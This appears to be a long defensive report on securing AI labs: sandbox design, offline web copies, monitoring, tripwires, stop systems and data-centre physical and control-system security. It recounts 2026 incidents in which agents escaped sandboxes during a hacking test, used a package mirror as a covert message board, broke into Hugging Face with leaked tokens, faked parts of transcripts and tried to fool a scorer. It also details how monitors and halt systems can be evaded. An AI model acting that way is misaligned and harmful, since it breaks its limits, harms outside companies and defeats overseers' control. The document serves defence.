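A virtual machine can instead take exclusive control of a GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The driver then runs in the virtual machine's own kernel, so a flaw in the driver exposes only that machine. The server must also use a hardware unit called an IOMMU to restrict which memory the GPU can access. Otherwise, the sandboxed code could use the GPU to read the rest of the server's memory. Firecracker's designers left out passthrough to keep the program small, so a site that needs passthrough can run Kata Containers with a different hypervisor.

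Passthrough still leaves the card exposed. Data may remain in its memory, and altered firmware could survive a restart, so the site needs the same reset and firmware check between jobs as the training cluster. GPUs joined by a fast link should all go to the same job. NVIDIA's larger GPUs can be divided into up to seven parts with separate memory, but the parts still share a card. The confidential mode described earlier doesn't solve the problem, because it protects the virtual machine from the server, and the threat here is the virtual machine.

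The cheapest remedy is to keep GPUs away from code that doesn't need them. Ordinary software runs on CPUs alone, and the model that writes it runs elsewhere. Agents that do AI research do need GPUs, but giving each agent its own would be wasteful. Suppose 400 agents at the hypothetical laboratory each run one six-minute job an hour on a single GPU. Giving each one its own would take 400 GPUs, and the 20 servers for agents' code have only 160. If the agents send their jobs to a shared queue and each GPU takes a minute to reset after a job, 47 GPUs are enough on average. Every agent can contact the queue, so the laboratory has to secure it as carefully as the package mirror.

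### OpenAI's redesigned sandboxes

Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run a container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. It controlled network access separately, with rules that varied by workload. Some runs had no internet access, while others could use an internal package mirror or a web cache.

This separation helped for a while during the July incident. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the mirror's software, which the network rules allowed it to contact.

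The design that OpenAI adopted afterwards assumes that any single workload, service or server may fall to an attack:

- Untrusted or high-risk model code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- One set of network controls applies at the sandbox and an independent set applies across the cluster. Neither a workload nor a compromised service may change its own limits.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces each supporting service that a sandbox can still contact.
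- High-risk workloads get no internet access, whether direct or through another service. They may use only a cached copy of web content, where a task requires it.

Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that on Linux, OpenAI puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The container gives a program only the folders its task needs. Firewalls and access rules outside the server are meant to keep working even if a model takes over the server.

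The protection that the layers give together depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose an agent escapes its virtual machine in one run out of 1,000 and evades the outer network controls in one run out of 1,000. Over 20,000 runs, it would escape the virtual machine about 20 times. If the failures are unrelated, there is only a 2 per cent chance that it would ever do both in the same run.

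Failures are often related, however. Two firewalls may read their rules from the same file, or one stolen administrator account may control both. One agent may also leave its method where later agents can find it, as OpenAI's agents did, so one success can lead to many more. The laboratory should run different software at each layer and give each layer its own settings and administrators.

An organization also has to decide which workloads count as high-risk. In August, OpenAI applied its strictest rules to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model that it thought might have critical hacking ability. But a task's subject can be a poor guide to its risk, since in May agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein database had probed OpenAI's package mirror because they couldn't get files they needed. Classifying workloads by what the model can do would have caught more of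 this activity, and in October OpenAI removed live internet access from all frontier training.

### An offline copy of the web

Models still have to learn to search and browse. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, calls the company's substitute for the internet an "offline world". According to Huxiu, OpenAI saves many real web pages and builds a search index for them. Models practise on this collection, and can also run code and operate a computer within each task's permissions. Agents meant to cooperate can share specified resources.

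Saved pages are enough for reading, but nothing happens when a model presses "buy" or "post". For tasks that require such actions, a laboratory can run working imitations of websites. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shop, a forum, a content-management system and a collaborative software development site, all of which a laboratory can host itself. It scores the outcome, for example by checking whether the model created the requested repository.

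Giving a model saved copies of web pages is safer than giving it a proxy that fetches pages on request, because a store of saved pages has no connection that could forward the model's requests to other sites. OpenAI's earlier service, WebCache, gave some workloads access to the internet under central rules. In May, agents used it to send requests to Hugging Face with login tokens that other people had exposed online, and they created a repository there. One agent also set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face (OpenAI).

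The laboratory could build its own store in five steps:

1. Staff list the websites that each set of tasks needs.
2. A crawler outside the cluster downloads the pages without logging in anywhere.
3. A scanner removes exposed passwords, tokens and published answers to the tests.
4. Staff copy the remaining pages to a read-only server in the agents' segment and index them there.
5. If an agent requests a missing page, the server returns a plain error. It never adds the address to an automatic download list.

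Automatic downloads in step 5 would break the isolation, because a web address can carry a message. OpenAI's investigation found that agents in training had passed information to one another in the paths of web addresses. If a crawler fetched every missing address overnight, an agent could send data to an outside server by putting it in invented addresses on that server and requesting them.

Missing pages can also make tasks impossible. If a task needs ten pages and each has a 98 per cent chance of being in the store, all ten are available only 82 per cent of the time, so nearly one task in five is impossible. If each page's chance rises to 99.9 per cent, only about 1 per cent of tasks are impossible.

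Broken tasks are a security problem because they encourage models to look for other ways to complete them. The evaluation that led to the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. The equivalent check for the laboratory is to have a person or a weaker model finish each browsing task using only the saved pages.

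### Anthropic's decision in October

Anthropic ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October 2026, as Constantin reports. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

The new rule is stricter than Anthropic's August rules for outside testers, which allowed some cyber evaluations that needed the internet. For those, the company would work with the tester to determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that exceeded its limits. But a monitor has to intervene before the model acts, because nobody can take back a form the model has already submitted to a stranger's website. Ending internet access altogether removes the need to stop such actions in time.

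Anthropic's decision applies to evaluations and OpenAI's to frontier training, so neither amounts to a general ban on connecting unreleased models to the internet.

### What isolation costs

Offline tests are less realistic in some respects, because saved pages become outdated and don't block suspicious visitors or change their layout during a task. But every model gets the same pages, which makes scores easier to compare, and staff can remove the answers. OpenAI found that most cheating in its training runs consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history.

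A model that has practised only on copies of websites may also mistake the real web for another copy once customers connect it. Models may have made a similar mistake in Anthropic's July incidents. They had initially learned from their instructions that the environment was simulated, and the company's preliminary investigation suggests that they may have interpreted later evidence of a real connection to fit that belief. This risk is a reason to teach models to treat every website as real, and perhaps to run a short test with live access and the normal safeguards just before release.

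Research also slows down while a company rebuilds its sandboxes. After the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload individually. On 18 August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

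If the laboratory had 40 kinds of workload and each took one engineer three days to move, six engineers would need four weeks. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because ending a pause requires evidence from safety tests.

Even the new environments are not fully isolated. OpenAI says full isolation isn't possible yet because tests need some outside links to run and staff need them to monitor the tests (Constantin). These links carry performance measurements, logs and login checks (Huxiu). They are a weakness, since in one of OpenAI's own tests an agent escaped through the service that collected the measurements.

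The difficulty of isolating experimental models seems to come from how OpenAI's clusters currently work. The SL5 Standard would put protected models on a network with no outside connection, and an air-gapped site runs its own login server, log store and monitoring screens. A company that has spread these services across several networks would have to do a lot of rebuilding to meet the standard.

An intermediate step is to send logs out through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. An agent could still hide data in the logs, but it couldn't receive a reply through the diode, so it couldn't use that link to browse the web. Login checks need replies, so the login server would have to move inside the isolated network.

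### Choosing a boundary

The laboratory chooses a boundary by finding the task in the left-hand column and the model's capability along the top. An untested model goes in the last column, because its abilities may have grown since the previous checkpoint.

| Task | Weak at writing software | Writes software well | Finds and exploits new flaws, or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions, with software reading the output | Ordinary container for that software | gVisor | MicroVM |
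| Runs code on processors only | gVisor | MicroVM | MicroVM on servers reserved for this model |
| Runs code on GPUs | MicroVM with its own GPU | Dedicated machine | Dedicated machine in a separate segment |
| Attacks test systems with safeguards off | MicroVM | MicroVM on dedicated machines | Dedicated machines with no route off the site, or an air-gapped site |

Three of its workloads show how this works:

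| | Small published model | The laboratory's best model | New, untested checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Short Python programs for arithmetic | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Hacking tests with safeguards off |
| Boundary | gVisor | MicroVM, without a GPU | MicroVMs on two dedicated servers |
| Network | None | Package mirror and saved web pages | The model's interface only, served from the same isolated segment |
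| When it ends | Delete the container | Delete the microVM | Delete the microVMs, then reset the servers |

The coding tasks run in 2,000 microVMs at a time, or 100 on each of the 20 servers. Firecracker's memory overhead is five megabytes per microVM, or half a gigabyte per server. The microVMs' own kernels and files need more memory than that, but the laboratory can spare it.

The laboratory gives up some isolation in the hacking tests to finish them sooner. The 900 tasks take two hours each. Running one task at a time on each of the two servers, with a ten-minute reset in between, would take about 41 days. Running 25 at once on each server, each in its own microVM, with a reset after every batch, takes 39 hours. Agents in the same batch might still signal to one another through the processor's cache, as OpenAI's agents did in a test, so the laboratory never runs two attempts at the same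 task on one server at the same time.

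## Detecting a breach and stopping a run

Any isolation boundary may eventually fail. The harm then depends on how soon somebody notices and whether that person has the authority to stop the job. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July 2026, but the tests continued, and the company's models later broke into Hugging Face.

### What to record

Four kinds of record cover most of what happens on a cluster:

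| Record | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Logins, new credentials, new administrators | A job using another job's credential |
| Network | Connections, refused connections, name lookups, bytes sent | Probing, or a slow theft |
| Control plane | Changes to network rules, job labels and access policy | A job loosening its own limits |
| Host | Programs started, files opened, rights gained on a server | Code breaking out of its sandbox |

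After the July incident, OpenAI began setting a common baseline for identity, network and control-plane records across its research environments, and adding sensors to the servers. Each record should include the workload identity, so staff know which job to stop.

Staff should investigate refused connections, which are easy to ignore because the control worked. A job that has taken over its own virtual machine and then fails to reach the internet will probably try something else.

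AI jobs also leave a transcript of the model's reasoning and the commands it issued. This transcript is useful but not always accurate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. In those parts, the machine ran a different command from the one the transcript appeared to show. All the faking was small in scale, and the figure is approximate because AI agents did much of the reading, and the investigators describe them as often unreliable. A sensor outside the sandbox records which programs ran, so staff can check the transcript against that record.

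Sites also tend to delete logs too early. OpenAI's investigators found that agents first wrote a file to the package mirror on 20 April, 91 days before the company connected its models with the Hugging Face intrusion. A site that keeps logs for 90 days would have just deleted that record.

### Where to place tripwires

A tripwire is a decoy with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. OpenAI is adding some to its research environments but hasn't described them. The hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 GPUs could start with these:

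- A false administrator password in the environment template. It opens nothing, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm.
- A file of random numbers in the weight store, named like a checkpoint.
- An unused address in every network segment, which a job will hit if it scans the network.
- A made-up server name in a private settings file. A lookup of that name means somebody has read the file.

Tripwires produce only a few false alarms. A backup program reads every file, including the decoys, so the alarm has to recognise the program's identity. Hacking tests are harder to handle because agents may be supposed to hunt for passwords, so the decoys should lie outside the systems that agents are told to attack.

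A capable model may recognise a decoy or read about it. The laboratory should keep the list of tripwires out of its code repository and any documents its agents can search. Somebody also has to trigger each tripwire about once a month to test its alarm, since one with a broken alarm looks the same as one that nobody has triggered.

### The incident of July 2026

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with their usual safeguards reduced. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

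| Date | Boundary that failed | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Separation between jobs, and the block on internet access | Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | No general halt |
| 26–27 June | Access control on the package mirror | An alert about network scanning | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The mirror again, where agents had been running their own code | The mirror went down, and an alert followed | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and removed a shared credential |
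| 7–8 July | The block on internet access | No alert in OpenAI's account | Tests had resumed on 7 July, and agents were online by early 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal boundaries | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Hugging Face contained it and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | The boundary between the mirror and the servers around it | An alert about unusual use of identities | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

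METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took over a server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left on another company's service. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

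### Why the signals led to no halt

Some of the warnings never reached the right people. In early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The team that saw it in May may have thought it was a curious training result, which is roughly how it would look to someone outside security.

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to excuse. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other machines. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons. A likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so network scanning looked like part of the task. But the scanning was in OpenAI's research environment, and the mirror was there to supply packages. In a test like this, responders need to check whether the activity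 stayed within the permitted targets, because hacking itself is expected.

On 5 July, staff treated the matter as a security incident and blocked the flaws they knew about in the mirror. They restarted the tests two days later. But the agents still had impossible tasks and could still contact the mirror, so they had the same reason to look for another flaw and were still able to do so.

OpenAI had another chance to make the connection when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's mirror, so the two security teams might have made the connection three days earlier if they had compared evidence on 17 July. A laboratory that runs hacking tests should search its own logs whenever a victim reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

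Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have helped, because they wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. Before July, OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, not in every run that used tools. It has since said its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour with hindsight. A page would also have achieved little if whoever answered it had made the same judgement as on 27 June.

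### Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face faced tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that they had begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models by the time it contacted them. They had also replaced two of the stolen credentials.

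As Willison notes, the company disclosed that an AI agent system was responsible but that it could not tell which model was behind it. The victim therefore found and disclosed the intrusion before the laboratory that caused it knew about it.

The agents also got through Hugging Face's own boundaries, going from running code in one part of its systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a commercial interest in this view because Hugging Face's business is sharing models openly, but the separate investigations in July do support the narrower case for sharing evidence.

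### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline used a gap in the filtering of name lookups to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring, which had improved a great deal since July, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, while ChatGPT and its public interface kept running. The company added blocks in two independent layers and decided not to restart the run.

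### What OpenAI put in place

Much of OpenAI's monitoring system dates from August. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. These investigators read the model's reasoning and sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical boundary seems to have failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

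Staff now have to pause a run if they are uncertain. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when uncertain staff let the run continue.

OpenAI's monitoring takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored inference uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power the monitoring takes overall.

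The monitors still miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed earlier cases with a new monitor and rated every action it missed as low severity. In one of them, the model had tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. That rating seems lenient, since the July incident also began with agents' failed attempts to gain access.

The newest part is a central stop system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

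1. A monitor sends the system the number of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job asks for model output, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission to run.
3. If the stop system has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.

The halt takes up to 35 seconds because of a caching layer in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. An attacker can therefore use an outage to stop OpenAI's frontier research but not to keep a job running, which would be worse.

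Blocking further output from the model stops it from making new decisions, but a program it has already started, such as a file upload, may keep running. The laboratory should freeze the sandbox and cut its network connections at the same moment.

After the failed shutdown in September, automatic stopping matters more than how quickly on-call staff respond. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the safeguards OpenAI described in November include an automatic stop when monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

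### How much can leave before the halt

If every step takes as long as OpenAI's targets allow, a job runs for 30 minutes before the alert, 30 minutes while staff investigate and 35 seconds while the halt takes effect. That makes 3,635 seconds, in which this much data can leave:

| Outbound rate | Data sent in 3,635 seconds | Share of the laboratory's 800 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Mbit/s, under the bandwidth cap | About 0.7 GB | 0.09% |
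| 1 Gbit/s, without a cap | About 454 GB | 57% |

Without the cap, a thief who rounded the weights to four bits each could send out the whole model in under 27 minutes, before the first alert was due. With the cap, the laboratory would lose very little of its model even if it responded slowly, though small secrets could still get out.

The 35-second halt makes up only 1 per cent of the total. Making it instant would keep about 4 GB from being sent over the fast connection, while cutting the investigation from 30 minutes to five would keep back 188 GB. In September, the two and a half hours after the alert would have been enough to send 1.1 terabytes at 1 Gbit/s, more than the whole model.

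These figures also leave out any delay before monitoring detects the activity. OpenAI counts its first 30 minutes from when its system flags a concern, and in July agents had been online for over 11 days before the alert that led to a halt.

### False alarms and wrongful halts

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the laboratory makes 20,000 runs, two of which break a boundary. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs will raise about 200 false alarms and about two real ones. After a few weeks of this, staff will expect every alarm to be false.

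A second, more resource-intensive check on the flagged runs helps a lot. If it clears 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, about ten false alarms remain, and roughly one alarm in seven is real. But the two checks together miss about 10 per cent of real cases instead of 5. OpenAI presumably uses layers to reduce false alarms too.

Whether to halt depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss from ignoring a real one and *C* the cost of a halt, pausing is worthwhile when

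*p* × *L* > *C*

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, pausing an evaluation on eight GPUs for an hour costs $24. Stopping the laboratory's 1,600-GPU training run for an hour, and losing another half-hour of work since the last checkpoint, costs $7,200. If a breach would cost $10 million, even stopping the training run is worth the money when the chance of a real breach is above about one in 1,400.

By this calculation, the laboratory should pause on almost every serious alarm, including unfiltered ones. But if each of the 200 false alarms stopped the whole training run, the laboratory would lose 300 hours, or more than 12 days, and researchers would start asking for their jobs to be exempt. It should therefore pause only the smallest group of jobs that could be involved, though that may be more than one job. In July, hundreds of agents in supposedly separate runs were sharing what they found, so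 stopping any one of them would have changed little. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task, which suits this problem better than stopping a single job.

Stopping a run can do damage beyond the loss of computing time. Deleting a sandbox destroys evidence, so staff should first freeze it and copy its memory and disk. If the suspect servers also handle customer requests, stopping them interrupts that service.

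If training penalises whatever a monitor flags in a model's reasoning, the model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats this as a separate design problem. It is safer to use the monitor to raise alarms and to be very careful about using it to set training rewards.

### Who may stop a run without asking

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September 2026 all fell on a weekend. Agents work through weekends, and the people who know a run best usually don't. Whoever is on call therefore needs the authority to stop a job without finding its owner or a manager. The laboratory adopts these rules:

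| Signal | What happens automatically | What one on-call person may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A job reaches the internet or uses a decoy password | The system freezes the job and cuts its network connections | Stop every job of the same kind |
| A monitor reports a likely boundary failure | It pages security and research staff, and pauses the job if nobody answers within ten minutes | Pause the job at once |
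| A shared service fails or behaves strangely | Jobs lose access to that service | Stop every job that has used it |
| Outbound traffic exceeds the answers served | It pages security staff | Cut the connection, even if customers lose service |

OpenAI lets paged responders end an experiment and is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. The laboratory's ten-minute limit is stricter than OpenAI's 30-minute limit, which is acceptable because most of the laboratory's pauses would affect a small evaluation.

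Nobody should be punished or criticized for stopping a training run in good faith, even if the halt proves unnecessary. An engineer who was repeatedly criticized for an unnecessary halt will wait for more evidence next time.

Restarting is less urgent than stopping, because nothing gets worse while the job stays off, so the laboratory requires two people to approve a restart, one of them from outside the team that owns the run. They need a written account of what the job did, which boundary failed and why the same job can't get out another way. The tests of 7 July would have had trouble meeting that last condition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues.

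The US government may also gain the power to order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July incident began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

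## Securing data centres and control systems that host AI

Every AI data centre depends on operational technology for power and cooling. A cluster stops if it loses either, and the systems that supply them are often easier to attack than the cluster itself. Some power, water and transport operators now also run AI alongside their own operational technology.

### How an attack on the building reaches the cluster

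A building-management system reads sensors and sends commands to small controllers on the chillers, pumps, fans and switchgear. A false command can do as much damage as a broken machine:

| System | What a false command could do | A safeguard that needs no network |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Stop the pumps or raise the target temperature | A heat switch that shuts the servers down |
| Power | Open a breaker or disable the backup generators | Protective relays and hand-operated breakers |
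| Fire protection | Release water or gas onto working servers | A separate panel with its own sensors |
| Doors | Let an intruder in or lock staff out | Mechanical keys and a guard |

The hypothetical laboratory's 250 servers draw about 10 kilowatts each, or 2.5 megawatts in total, and nearly all of that becomes heat. Suppose 10,000 litres of circulating water carry the heat away. Warming this water by one degree takes about 42 megajoules. If the chillers stop, the water warms by a degree every 17 seconds, and by ten degrees in under three minutes.

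The GPUs will probably survive, because they slow down and then switch themselves off when they overheat. But the training run stops and loses any progress since the last checkpoint, and an attacker who succeeds once can repeat the attack daily. Three minutes is too short for an on-call engineer to respond, so the shutdown has to be automatic and local.

Old controllers usually can't check who sent a command, so they execute any correctly formed one that reaches them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US departments, explains that most control networks run without authentication or encryption. Some newer protocols have secure versions, such as BACnet/SC for building equipment, but installers often leave the security features off so that new devices will work with old ones.

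Control-system equipment can stay in service for decades, so replacing it takes a long time. Patching may require a shutdown, and installing security software may void the warranty. Even an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline, so CISA recommends building the device inventory by monitoring existing traffic.

Intruders often reach control systems from the office network. If the two networks share accounts, someone who steals the office directory may be able to log in to the cooling plant's controls.

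### Placing enforcement in front of old equipment

Because the controller can't enforce a policy, the site puts an enforcement point in front of it. At the laboratory, changing a chiller's target temperature works like this:

1. A technician logs in with a hardware key to a jump host, a bastion that is the only remote way in. Its accounts are separate from the office's.
2. The jump host checks for an open work order, allows a one-hour session and records it.
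3. A gateway reads each command. It lets this technician set this one value, between 16 and 24 degrees, and blocks everything else.
4. The gateway passes the command to the controller in the old, unprotected form.

The third step applies least privilege to individual values inside a controller, which CISA suggests as a form of fine-grained segmentation. The fourth step is the weak point because anyone who plugs a laptop in behind the gateway can still command the chiller. The cabinet and its cables therefore form an implicit trust zone. The laboratory should lock the cabinets and keep cooling, power and fire protection in separate segments.

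CISA generally prioritizes signing commands over encrypting them where equipment supports it. Signing shows who sent a command, and an expired certificate is less likely to halt the plant if the messages are unencrypted.

A data diode can pass sensor readings out of the building network, so the cluster's scheduler can detect that a room is getting hot without being able to send anything back. No job on the cluster needs a route to the building network, and an AI workload that could reach the power controls could shut down the servers that monitor it.

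The usual rule of blocking whatever looks doubtful needs care in control systems, because a blocked command to a cooling pump may cause the outage the attacker wanted, while a blocked file request only delays a researcher. CISA therefore insists on emergency access and advises security staff to agree with plant operators beforehand on what they may disconnect and for how long. Each segment should be able to keep running on its own.

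Unusual commands are easier to spot in a cooling plant than on a research cluster, because the plant does much the same thing every day. A command to switch off a backup controller should raise an alarm even when it comes from a valid account.

### Doors, deliveries and contractors

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals called physical security a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Physical security ranked above ransomware. The threat includes insiders, who may already have a badge and a reason to be near the servers.

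For the most sensitive sites, Thiergart and colleagues require every entrance to have a mantrap, a small space between two doors that stops a stranger from following an employee in. They also want several layers of security outside the protected area, to give guards a chance to notice an intruder before the last door. How much of the government rulebook a site needs to follow depends on whether its operators are guarding against theft alone or sabotage as well.

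Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting, the top two of which include interviews with the employee and their referees. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

New hardware can carry an attack past all of these doors. The SL5 draft calls for approved suppliers, counterfeit detection and inspection for tampering. The laboratory's version has four steps:

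1. The supplier sends the serial numbers separately from the servers.
2. Staff compare the numbers and check the seals before anything enters the server hall.
3. Each server starts on an isolated network without credentials, where staff reinstall its firmware and check its attestation.
4. Staff open a random sample and compare the circuit boards with photographs of a known good server.

If one of 250 servers has been altered, opening 25 of them gives only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If five have been altered, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 41 per cent. The cheaper checks in steps 2 and 3 should therefore cover every server, though they might miss a carefully hidden chip.

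Maintenance contractors need access to equipment that can't authenticate them. If a chiller company has a permanent remote connection, anyone who breaks into the company can use that standing privilege too. The laboratory therefore opens the connection only for scheduled visits, a restriction that CISA notes is common.

An escort should stay with the contractor on site, and the contractor should use one of the laboratory's laptops. A contractor's own laptop has probably been connected to many other companies' equipment, and plugging it in behind the gateway bypasses most of the protection. Updates on USB sticks need a signature check and a scan before use.

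### Physical attacks in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes damage to the buildings, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

Six months later, AWS gave up on restoring some of the data. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that the data in one of the three UAE zones was unrecoverable. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying the data they could still reach.

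In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, the Russian internet company, after Russia struck Ukrainian data centres. One was a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Russians had trouble with email, payments and navigation. The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American chips Russia can't easily replace.

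The United States has had smaller incidents. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of entering a substation in Mesa, Arizona, on 21 June and causing an explosion. Rossmann (2026) reported in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* that the substation supplies a nearby data centre. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) says the man also injured himself. The case is undecided, and the substation's location alone doesn't show that the data centre was the target.

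In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of an official who had supported a data centre, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

Zero trust can't protect a data centre from a drone attack. Data centres are large and immobile, and many depend on equipment outside their fences. HSToday's *Interdependency* reports that new high-voltage transformers and gas turbines can take two to five years to arrive. Operators can buy spare parts and a second power connection, but their data will survive the loss of a whole building only if they keep a copy somewhere else.

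That conflicts somewhat with the earlier advice to keep as few copies of the weights as possible. The laboratory can keep one encrypted backup in another region and the key in a third place. Storing 800 gigabytes costs little. Staff should practise restoring the backup, since the people who know the main site may be unavailable when it is needed.

### Rules for AI near a utility's controls

At power, water and transport operators, AI is a recent addition to sites where the equipment that needs protecting may supply a whole city. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025, sets out four principles: understanding AI, considering whether it suits the task, establishing governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafes. The document states that it is voluntary.

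Most of the practical advice concerns three things.

Data should flow outward from the control network. CISA prefers designs in which that network pushes data to the AI system without giving it lasting access. For data going to the business network, it recommends one-way transfers through a monitored holding area. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections is weaker than a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction, because replies come back through the firewall over the same connection and may carry an attack.

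**People should make safety decisions.** CISA asks operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and warns that problems can grow before anyone notices. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models belong mainly on the business network. Smaller predictive models can run closer to the machines, for example to spot a failing pump.

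**The plant must work without the AI.** Operators should set thresholds at which the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They also have to keep their skills, because after three years of following a program's advice they may have forgotten how to run the plant without it.

CISA also tells operators to question suppliers, who increasingly build AI into ordinary equipment. A buyer should ask whether the AI can run without an internet connection, whether the operator can switch it off, and whether the supplier will train on the plant's data. Readings used in training may be recoverable from the model long after the operator has deleted them.

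The principles leave some hard questions open. CISA doubts whether current methods for explaining a model's output are good enough for industrial control, and notes that most AI standards were written for office IT. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the security company e2e-assure warns that actual controls lag behind the official advice. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells security services, but the age of the equipment makes its claim believable.

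### A forecasting tool at a water utility

Suppose a utility serves 100,000 people, who use 250 litres each a day, or 25 million litres together. It wants AI to forecast tomorrow's demand and suggest when to pump, so that it can use cheaper electricity. The utility gives the tool these permissions:

| Information or equipment | What the tool may do |
|---|---|
| Flow, pressure and tank levels | Read a copy, updated every five minutes |
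| Weather, holidays and electricity prices | Read from the business network |
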